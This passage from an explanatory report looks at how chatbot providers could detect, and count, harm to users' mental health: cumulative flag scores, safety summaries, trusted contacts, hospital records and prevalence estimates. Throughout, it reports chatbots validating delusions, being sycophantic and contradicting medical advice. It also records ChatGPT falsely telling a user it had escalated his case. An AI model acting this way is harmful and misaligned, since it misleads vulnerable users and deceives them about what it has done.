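Suppose the provider chooses settings at which an unaffected user triggers a false alarm once in 1,000 weeks on average, or about once in 19 years. With 100 million users, these settings would produce about 100,000 false alarms a week, or 5.2 million a year. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the false alarms alone would occupy more than 400 full-time staff.

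Current review teams seem to be far smaller. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

The provider can cut false alarms by raising the alarm level h, but real alarms then come later. With h = 10, Leon's total is still below it after eight weeks. Allan Brooks's delusional spiral lasted about a month, so a system that updates weekly and waits for strong evidence might not have responded until it was over. Daily updates would help with very heavy users, who produce enough replies in a day to give a usable rate.

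How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot becomes more willing to question a belief or suggests ringing a friend. Contacting someone else is much more intrusive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. The company may notify that person after both automated systems and trained reviewers have found cause for concern. A provider could set a low h for changing the chatbot's replies and a much higher h for contacting someone else.

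### Reading a summary of the whole history

A language model could read a summary of Maya's two months and find that she mentions her friend less and less, that the chatbot has never suggested ringing back, and that she now spends every evening in the chat. It could find all this even if no reply had been flagged. Adding up flags would miss most of the chatbot's failure, because it lies in what the chatbot didn't write.

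Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, measured how common such omissions are. They ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, with simulated users based on chat histories donated by 22 people. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The assistant was the open model Gemma with a memory system.

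Clearly unproductive behaviour appeared in only 1.8% of the scored sessions, so a detector of bad replies would have found very little wrong with most of these conversations. Omissions, where the assistant left out support that the project's clinicians expected, were most often failures to follow up or plan next steps. When the user never returned to the crisis, the omission rate was 59% for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. The rates fell to between 31% and 67% when the user brought up the crisis again.

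The same study gives reason to doubt that a summary solves the problem, because the assistant had the relevant history but didn't always use it well. Even with dated notes on earlier sessions in its context, it gave advice too early for the user's state in 7.4% of its advice turns after a crisis, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches. A model that only monitors conversations might do better, since it doesn't have to reply, but it could also overlook what matters in a long file.

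Summaries also contain errors. To build the simulated users, Min and colleagues had a language model extract facts from the real chats, and human reviewers judged 83.6% of a sample of 244 to be faithful. If errors were independent, a summary of ten such facts would have only about a 17% chance of being entirely correct. Some errors would be harmless, but a note that attributed a fictional character's suicide plan to the novelist could distort every later assessment. A summary may also leave out the chatbot's corrections, as the memory notes that Bensal and colleagues tested tended to do.

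A provider can estimate roughly in advance how often a cumulative sum will raise a false alarm. For a model that reads summaries, it would have to measure the rate by running the model on many users whom it had good reason to think were well. Having the model read every user's history would also be expensive. The provider could limit it to histories that set off the cumulative sum, but that would exclude Maya's. It would need to add a random sample of users with no alarms to estimate how many cases like hers it was missing.

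Published tests provide little evidence about which method works best over weeks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) presents a scorer for whole conversations that ranks a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 92% of the time. But in that test, the harmful conversations are attempts to get forbidden content, and every conversation has only three user messages.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

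In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had begun using "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for example to refuse to give a detail that would look harmless without the history. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

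The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't currently cover delusions or emotional reliance, so neither Maya's withdrawal nor most of Brooks's conversations seem to qualify. OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" and separately from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. Turning off memory doesn't disable safety features of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

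OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Across separate conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

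These results are promising, but the percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after the change. A 39% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. The factuality score is an average, so it could reflect many small errors or a few serious fabrications. OpenAI also didn't publish how long it keeps the summaries, how many users have one, or how often the system writes one for someone who is not at risk.

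OpenAI uses the summaries to guide ChatGPT's replies and doesn't describe them as a way to count harm. It could adapt them to do so by recording how many users get a first summary each week. That number would track how many people the system classifies as at high risk, although it would also change whenever OpenAI adjusted the criteria. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, where figures like these would be useful.

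Outsiders can't easily check a system that relies on a user's chat history. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on a different OpenAI feature, alerts to parents. Its testers received no alerts after explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI disputes the testing. New accounts are enough to check responses to explicit messages, but a test of slow escalation would need accounts that testers had used realistically for weeks.

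### Comparable systems at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta all describe detecting signals of suicide and self-harm risk, but their public descriptions don't include combining those signals across a user's chats. They may have internal systems that do this.

Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, automated systems look for signs of risk in Claude's consumer app and trigger a banner with crisis services. The company says the classifier involved scans "active conversations". For misuse, Anthropic goes further by using hierarchical summarization, which condenses an individual user's interactions in stages and flags potential harms for human review. This technique could probably be adapted to wellbeing, though it would need different instructions to look for loneliness instead of malicious requests.

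Google updated Gemini's crisis support in April 2026 (Jones Bell and Richardson, *An update on our mental health work*, 2026). Gemini has a simple form of memory within one chat. Once it detects possible suicide or self-harm risk, the option to contact a helpline stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to HMP Global's *Gemini is making it faster for distressed users to reach mental health* (2026).

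Meta AI can alert a supervising parent if a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that a dedicated AI system flags chats and that people review each flagged chat before an alert goes out. Human review makes false alarms less likely to reach parents, but reviewers might never see a teenager's chats if each one falls just short of being flagged.

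Scores are also harder to combine when a company builds its app on another company's model, because the model's developer may keep no record of the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks become visible only across multiple interactions, while its existing safety systems for customers whose data it doesn't retain judge each interaction alone. OpenAI is testing a replacement that would send it a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic instead requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's system is for detecting misuse, but a similar design could let the developer of a companion app's model follow a user's risk over time without reading the chats.

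### Gaps in the record

Every method depends on a continuous record of one person, which the provider often doesn't have. For long-time users, the record may start too late. In early 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. If someone was already in a spiral when scoring began, their baseline would include the spiral as normal behavior.

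**Deleted chats.** OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, commits the company to removing deleted data within 30 days unless it has security, safety or legal reasons to keep it longer. If Maya cleared her history every month, a model that worked from the stored text might never have the messages from her first and eighth weeks at the same time. A cumulative sum would still work, because it needs only the previous total, not the old messages. Whether a provider should keep a risk score from a deleted chat is also a privacy question.

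**Several accounts and products.** If Leon divided his chats evenly between two accounts, each would show the same number of flags per 100 replies, and the cumulative sum would still work, though with half as much data. A sum based on raw counts would fail, because each account's total would reach only 0.5 by week 8. But people probably don't divide their chats evenly. Someone might use one account for work and another for late-night conversations, and a family might share one account.

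Moving to another company's chatbot resets the record. If Leon switched after week 5 and the new provider used the same detector and settings, its sum would start at 0 and the alarm would come in week 8 instead of week 7. A personal baseline would do much worse, because the new provider would treat his 4 or 5 flags a week as normal.

**Model updates.** A new version of the chatbot or the detector can change everyone's scores at once. If a new detector added one flag per 100 replies, a user who had always had 2 would have 3, and the cumulative sum would raise an alarm after five weeks even though the conversations had not changed. A provider can prevent this false alarm by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of chats and adjusting the allowance.

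Improving the chatbot can lower a user's total even if the user is no better. Suppose the provider replaced Leon's chatbot after week 6 with one whose replies were never flagged. His total would drop from 4 to 0 in two weeks, but he might be just as convinced of whatever the old chatbot had encouraged him to believe. The total is based only on the chatbot's replies, so the provider would need to score Leon's own messages separately to find out whether he had improved.

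The provider also has to decide how to score weeks in which a user sends no messages. If it counts them as zero flags, a total of 4 falls to zero after two weeks of silence. If it freezes the total, a user who returns after six months could set off an alarm with one slightly bad week. It is probably safer to freeze the total for a few weeks and then reduce it gradually.

A user may stop using the chatbot because they have recovered and are seeing friends again, or because they are in hospital or have died. If a provider averages scores only over people who are still active, the average looks better in either case. The logs don't show which of these happened, so the provider would have to ask the user or someone who knows them.

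## What can companies learn from users, families and clinicians that chat logs do not show?

Users, families and clinicians can tell a company what happened in a user's life, such as whether they lost a job, went into hospital, recovered or died. They can also supply the medical history that a chat log usually lacks. But a company can't reliably count cases from these reports, because nobody knows what share of cases reaches it.

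Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Months later, the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Until then, her family had not seen the conversations, and OpenAI's logs would have shown that she stopped writing but not that she had died.

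### How news of an outcome reaches a company

Companies can learn about harm most directly from a user's complaint, but the user has to recognise the harm and then find someone to tell. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his case, and a user who believed that would have no reason to write to the company.

Families often notice a change in behaviour without knowing about the conversations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and cold symptoms, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively, so the messages alone don't explain her illness.

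In an April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists, three in four said that patients had talked about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026). But *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes cases in which the clinician knew that the patient used a chatbot but not what the patient had told it. And in a national US survey, 63.3% of those aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not discussed this with anyone, according to Awesome Capital's *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026).

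Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a forensic psychiatrist who found that chatbot use had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she evaluated for violent felony charges. Tallies like this are useful warnings, but they come from clinicians who see unusually ill people and who noticed a pattern.

Lawsuits can bring chat histories and medical records together, since the parties can demand both. But only some families sue, and Rottenberg's parents chose not to. Her mother, a journalist, wrote about the death instead.

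The press favours the most serious cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found that journalists reported suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than any other outcome. A newspaper is unlikely to write about someone like Maya, who stopped seeing her friends.

Incident databases collect cases from the other channels and can distort them further. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose entries don't represent its official views. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a study of 54,000 Danish patients found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thinking, and the monitor classifies this as harm that has already happened. But the researchers found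 possible harm in 38 of those patients, and they emphasise in Aarhus University's *New research* that they haven't shown a direct causal link. A count of database entries would also treat the 38 patients as one incident.

### The 185 reports to the Human Line Project

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, the support group that also helped recruit for the chat-log study. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the group's website had a form for people harmed by a chatbot and those who knew them. The group removed names and contact details and passed 237 responses to researchers at King's College London, who discarded duplicates and answers with too little detail. This left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience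 coded every account, and a third person settled disagreements.

The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55%). Of these, 57% involved grandiose beliefs (an exaggerated sense of one's own importance or powers) and 34% involved beliefs about being persecuted. The most common theme was the belief that the AI was conscious (46%), followed by religious beliefs (18%), mystical ideas (17%) and supposed scientific discoveries (16%).

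In 49% of the reports with delusions, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share could easily be higher, because a short account may leave out the chatbot's replies. Only three of the 185 reports described the chatbot challenging a belief. Chat logs are a much better source for this, since they contain every reply.

In 70.8% of reports, the two raters agreed on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52, which is moderate). Some of the roughly 54 disagreements may have been only between "present" and "possibly mentioned". Agreement was better on concrete events, with a kappa of 0.74 for hospital admission and 1.00 for death by suicide. Kappa was only 0.35 for whether the illness was new and for whether the person had recovered. A company can therefore trust such reports more about events than about the person's illness.

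The reports describe 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs, 17 lost homes and four deaths by suicide. The most common outcome was social isolation, which appears in 105 reports, while suicidal thoughts appear in 11. This differs greatly from press accounts, which suggests that news coverage leaves out much of the harm that most resembles Maya's.

People also reported different things depending on whether they were describing their own experience or someone else's. Isolation appears in 84% of the second-hand accounts but in 31% of the first-hand ones. A chatbot that encouraged harm appears in 21% of the first-hand accounts but in only one second-hand account. Similarly, the friend whose calls Maya stopped answering could report her withdrawal but would not know about the fifty replies that supported it. Part of the gap in reported isolation may come from the form, which directly asked relatives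 and friends whether the person had become isolated.

Among the 86 reports that dated the onset of harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory across chats, so a connection is plausible. But chatbot use was also growing, and the reporting form opened that August, when people remembered recent cases best. Only 64 reports said how long the person had used the chatbot, with a median of 12 months. That figure covers the whole period of use, so it doesn't show how long the harm took to develop.

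Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early warning, and voluntary reports can't support much more than that. The total number of cases depends on the unknown share that gets reported. The 185 reports would represent 1,850 cases if one in ten was reported, and 1.85 million if one in 10,000 was. Voluntary reports of side effects in medicine have the same problem. The collection also can't show which chatbot is most dangerous. ChatGPT appears in 68% of reports, but it is also the most widely used.

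### What hospital records add

A hospital knows how many patients it has treated, so a search of its records gives a count out of a known total. In the Danish study, researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. Of about 10.7 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, 181 contained one of the terms. Two researchers read these and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. The notes also described apparently constructive uses by 32 patients, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

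Zachary Bergson and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they classified 28 as having psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so a simple keyword count would have doubled the total.

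The two hospitals' rates are similar if the Danish count includes only delusions, at about 2 patients per 10,000 in Denmark and 1.3 at Vanderbilt. Both figures include only cases where a clinician asked about chatbots or a patient mentioned one, and the clinician wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right, because nobody questioned the patients systematically, but the records can't show how many cases they miss. They also can't give a rate among chatbot users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that few estimates exist of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health.

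Clinicians can often tell whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, which a chat log rarely shows. At Vanderbilt, the raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. This gives some support to the view that illness often precedes heavy use. But 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, so many probably had no diagnosis when the chatbot began to worsen their symptoms, and a provider that protected only users with a known psychotic illness would miss them.

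Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that the model was sycophantic. The timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because the period after its release was longer than the period before it and chatbots became far more popular.

Case reports show how much a medical history can change the interpretation of a chat log. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs, although the messages alone might suggest that the chatbot had caused it.

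Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from US tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported the belief. He wrote to politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time. One case can't prove that the chatbot caused the mania, which sometimes appears without warning in people of his age, but doctors did rule out physical illness and drug use.

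### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, lets users nominate an adult who knows them, who then has a week to accept. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that indicates serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers also see serious danger, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message leaves out details of the chat to protect the user's privacy.

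The contact who receives an alert may soon learn that the user is safe, is in hospital or was only writing a story, which the company can't tell from the log. With the user's consent, OpenAI could ask the contact a few weeks later what they found and whether the user got help. The answers would show how many alerts were justified, though not how many people the system missed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any such follow-up.

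The feature has a narrower purpose. OpenAI states in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system, and it tells contacts that they are not solely responsible for the user's safety. The feature also doesn't cover delusions or emotional reliance. Maya's conversations would not trigger an alert, and by the eighth week she might have nobody left to nominate.

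Users may not know that the feature exists. When a producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), nothing in the set-up mentioned it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may make them reluctant to name a contact. Outcomes reported by contacts would therefore cover an unusually well-connected group of users.

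*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested a more direct approach, in which clinicians phoned users. In the second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used a mental health chatbot called Sona. A language model checked each finished conversation for signs of suicide risk, and a questionnaire asked about suicidal thoughts directly. Over 30 days the system raised 284 alerts about 172 people. Most of the alerts came from asking people directly and only 50 came from conversations, although the study doesn't show how many people either method missed.

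Clinicians began trying to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but reached only 73 of the 172, although all of them had joined the study knowing that someone might call. A company that phoned ordinary chatbot users would probably reach a smaller share.

### The privacy cost of finding out

To learn more about outcomes, a company has to hold more information about its users' health. Even a risk score is sensitive, because it marks someone as possibly suicidal or psychotic, and it may be wrong. Consent is also difficult, because a user may agree to monitoring while well and object to it when ill. A relative who reports a case also discloses another person's illness, perhaps without asking them.

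Studying harm that develops slowly requires keeping chats for a long time, but OpenAI normally deletes cleared chats within 30 days. Østergaard's patient took eight weeks to become ill, and his doctors confirmed his recovery seven months after he left hospital. To connect his chats with that outcome, a researcher would need to keep them, or scores based on them, for most of a year. Removing names may not protect patients well enough when cases are rare. The Danish researchers could not describe individual patients or publish any count below five, because readers might have identified someone.

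Monitoring could also discourage the candid messages it depends on. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people who feel like a burden, partly because a chatbot is always available and doesn't judge them. If these users learn that a stranger may read their messages, some may write less openly or move to a product with weaker safeguards. The company would then miss warning signs, and the user might no longer have anywhere to talk about how they feel.

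Companies can choose between methods that intrude on users to very different degrees:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the chatbot's replies | How often the model behaves in risky ways | Everything that happens to the user | Fairly low, though replies often repeat what users wrote |
| Aggregated analysis of chats | Trends across large groups | Individual histories and most outcomes | Low if only totals leave the system, higher for small groups |
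| Opt-in follow-up surveys | Sleep, work, friendships and hospital stays | People who are too ill or unwilling to answer | Moderate, because health answers are tied to an account |
| Supervised access for researchers | How chats relate to medical records | People who refuse or never seek care | High per person, but for few people |

Surveys can supply some of the outcomes that Akpinar and colleagues note are missing from a company's usage data. But they can greatly underestimate harm if the people who were harmed are less likely to answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users went into hospital in one month, and 10% of those 100 answered a survey, compared with 30% of everyone else. The survey would put the hospital rate at about 0.3%, when the true rate was 1%. A company could reduce this error by asking volunteers in advance to name someone who could answer for them.

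With supervised access to patients' chat logs and health records, researchers don't have to rely on users' own accounts of their illness. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether a change in the chats came before or after a relapse, but researchers would still learn little about people who never reach a clinic.

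### More monitoring or less?

The best reason for more monitoring is that in cases like Rottenberg's, only the company has the warning signs, and families and therapists can't act on conversations they don't know about. Lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people may also come before an obvious crisis, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out, so waiting for a hospital admission means acting too late. Psychiatric Times (2025) criticised companies for not carefully tracking or openly reporting harm. Ryan McBain and colleagues, quoted by Epocrates, argue that standardised reporting would let regulators compare chatbots and see what changes after an update.

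The best reason to read fewer conversations is that everyone loses privacy while the benefit is unproven. Researchers have not yet shown that flags on a chatbot's replies predict injury, and the Sona clinicians could not reach most of the people their system flagged. Reading more conversations would mainly produce more flags. It wouldn't tell a company who lost a job or recovered, and it could drive away people who have nobody else to confide in.

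This objection is much stronger against reading more chats than against asking users more questions. A company could follow a few thousand randomly chosen volunteers, including people with many flags and people with none, and compare their sleep, work and friendships over several months. That would test whether people with more flags fare worse, and it would intrude on privacy much less than having staff review millions of conversations. Psychosis and suicide are too rare for a survey of that size to measure, so the company would still need to learn about them from hospitals and families.

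## How many people are affected, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Nobody has counted how many people chatbots have harmed. The largest published counts are of warning signs in conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Percentages this small could easily be wrong, because a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would give a similar figure even if nobody had either problem.

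### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published the estimates in its post on sensitive conversations. The last column below shows them as numbers of people, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The newsletter Platformer calculated its figure of 560,000 the same way.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
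| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Depending on the overlap, the number of people with at least one sign could be between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

The two suicide percentages also have different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if their conversations had explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its count of messages also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. In the other rows the definitions match, so dividing the share of messages by the share of users gives a rough idea of how often the signs appear in affected users' messages. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would suggest psychosis or mania,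 and one in five would suggest attachment. They probably send more messages than average, which would make these fractions lower.

OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that "may change materially". It warns that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot when what is measured is so rare, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. If the company later reports a drop from 0.15% to 0.10%, the cause could be a better chatbot or just a narrower definition.

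Even accurate figures would measure signs in text, not harm that ChatGPT caused. A man who has had bipolar disorder for twenty years and describes a manic plan counts once, whether ChatGPT encouraged him or persuaded him to ring his doctor. Maya might not count until the eighth week, when she writes that only the chatbot understands her. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but some of those users may have been isolated long before they started.

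In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update its rates. At the earlier rate of 0.07%, that would mean more than 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. In May, OpenAI described high-risk conversations as rare, again without giving a rate.

In October 2026, OpenAI published figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. They average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures don't measure distress, and an average is little help in understanding the teenagers most at risk. Even a small percentage could be many people, since 1% of a hypothetical 10 million teenage users would be 100,000.

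### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues instead counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The conversations came from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as a severe distortion of beliefs. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make users easier to influence, such as a personal crisis or strong attachment to Claude. Finally, a tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that no researcher had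 to read an identifiable person's chat.

The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
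| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 475 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on Claude | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 475 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Anthropic's figure of one in 1,300, or 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who seem unwell, while Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude's replies could seriously mislead someone. Anthropic's severe category also includes replies with fabricated information, which needn't involve a delusion.

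The count depends heavily on how severe a harm must be to be included. Mild distortion of beliefs, such as leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected, is about twenty times as common as severe distortion. The count also depends on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of Claude's traffic. A companion app using the same model could therefore have a much higher overall rate, and Anthropic's figures can't be applied to other companies' products.

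Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human one. This is a lenient test for the severe category, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. Moderate distortion of beliefs is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus had rated just 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the severe count. The initial filter lowers the counts, because it missed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

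In the row on authority, severe cases are more than twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd. Some users called Claude "Master", but the classifier also wrongly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such errors and advise against treating the rates as precise.

Sharma and colleagues found that a distorted belief had apparently taken hold in 0.048% of conversations. They also found that in 0.018%, a user acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The 95% confidence interval for the belief figure is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error, not mistakes by the classifier.

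False alarms could have inflated these estimates, although Sharma and colleagues treat them as a likely lower bound. Opus checked for consequences only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, which for beliefs were about 0.5% of all conversations. If it had wrongly flagged consequences in one in ten of those, the errors alone would account for the whole 0.048%.

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't explain the whole increase.

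The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or better models may have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose 300 of 10,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and another 5,000 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 7,500 and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4%, even though there are still only 300 such conversations.

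Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor guide to harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it also rated their conversations above average, so a company that relied on bad ratings to detect harm would miss these cases.

### Why a rare condition produces so many false alarms

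Suppose a detector searches the chats of one million users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, really have signs of psychosis or mania. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it finds 630 of them and misses 70. Its precision then depends on how many of the other 999,300 users it wrongly flags.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
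| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

When a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy users, about 16 of every 17 people it flags are healthy, because healthy users outnumber real cases by more than a thousand to one. If 10% of users had the condition, the same detector's precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition, would be about 91%. Precision measured on a test set full of troubled conversations therefore doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

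OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, explaining that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test had 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, only about 8% of its positive results would be correct.

A precision of 39% may be good enough for a flag that only makes the chatbot a little more careful, but in a published count it means that most of the people counted were included by mistake.

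### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

If a provider knows how often its detector errs, it can estimate the true prevalence from the share of users flagged. The flagged share is the sum of the real cases found and the healthy users wrongly flagged:

observed = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

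If the observed share is 0.15%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.9%, the estimated prevalence is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.899, or about 0.06%. If the specificity is 99.85% instead, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

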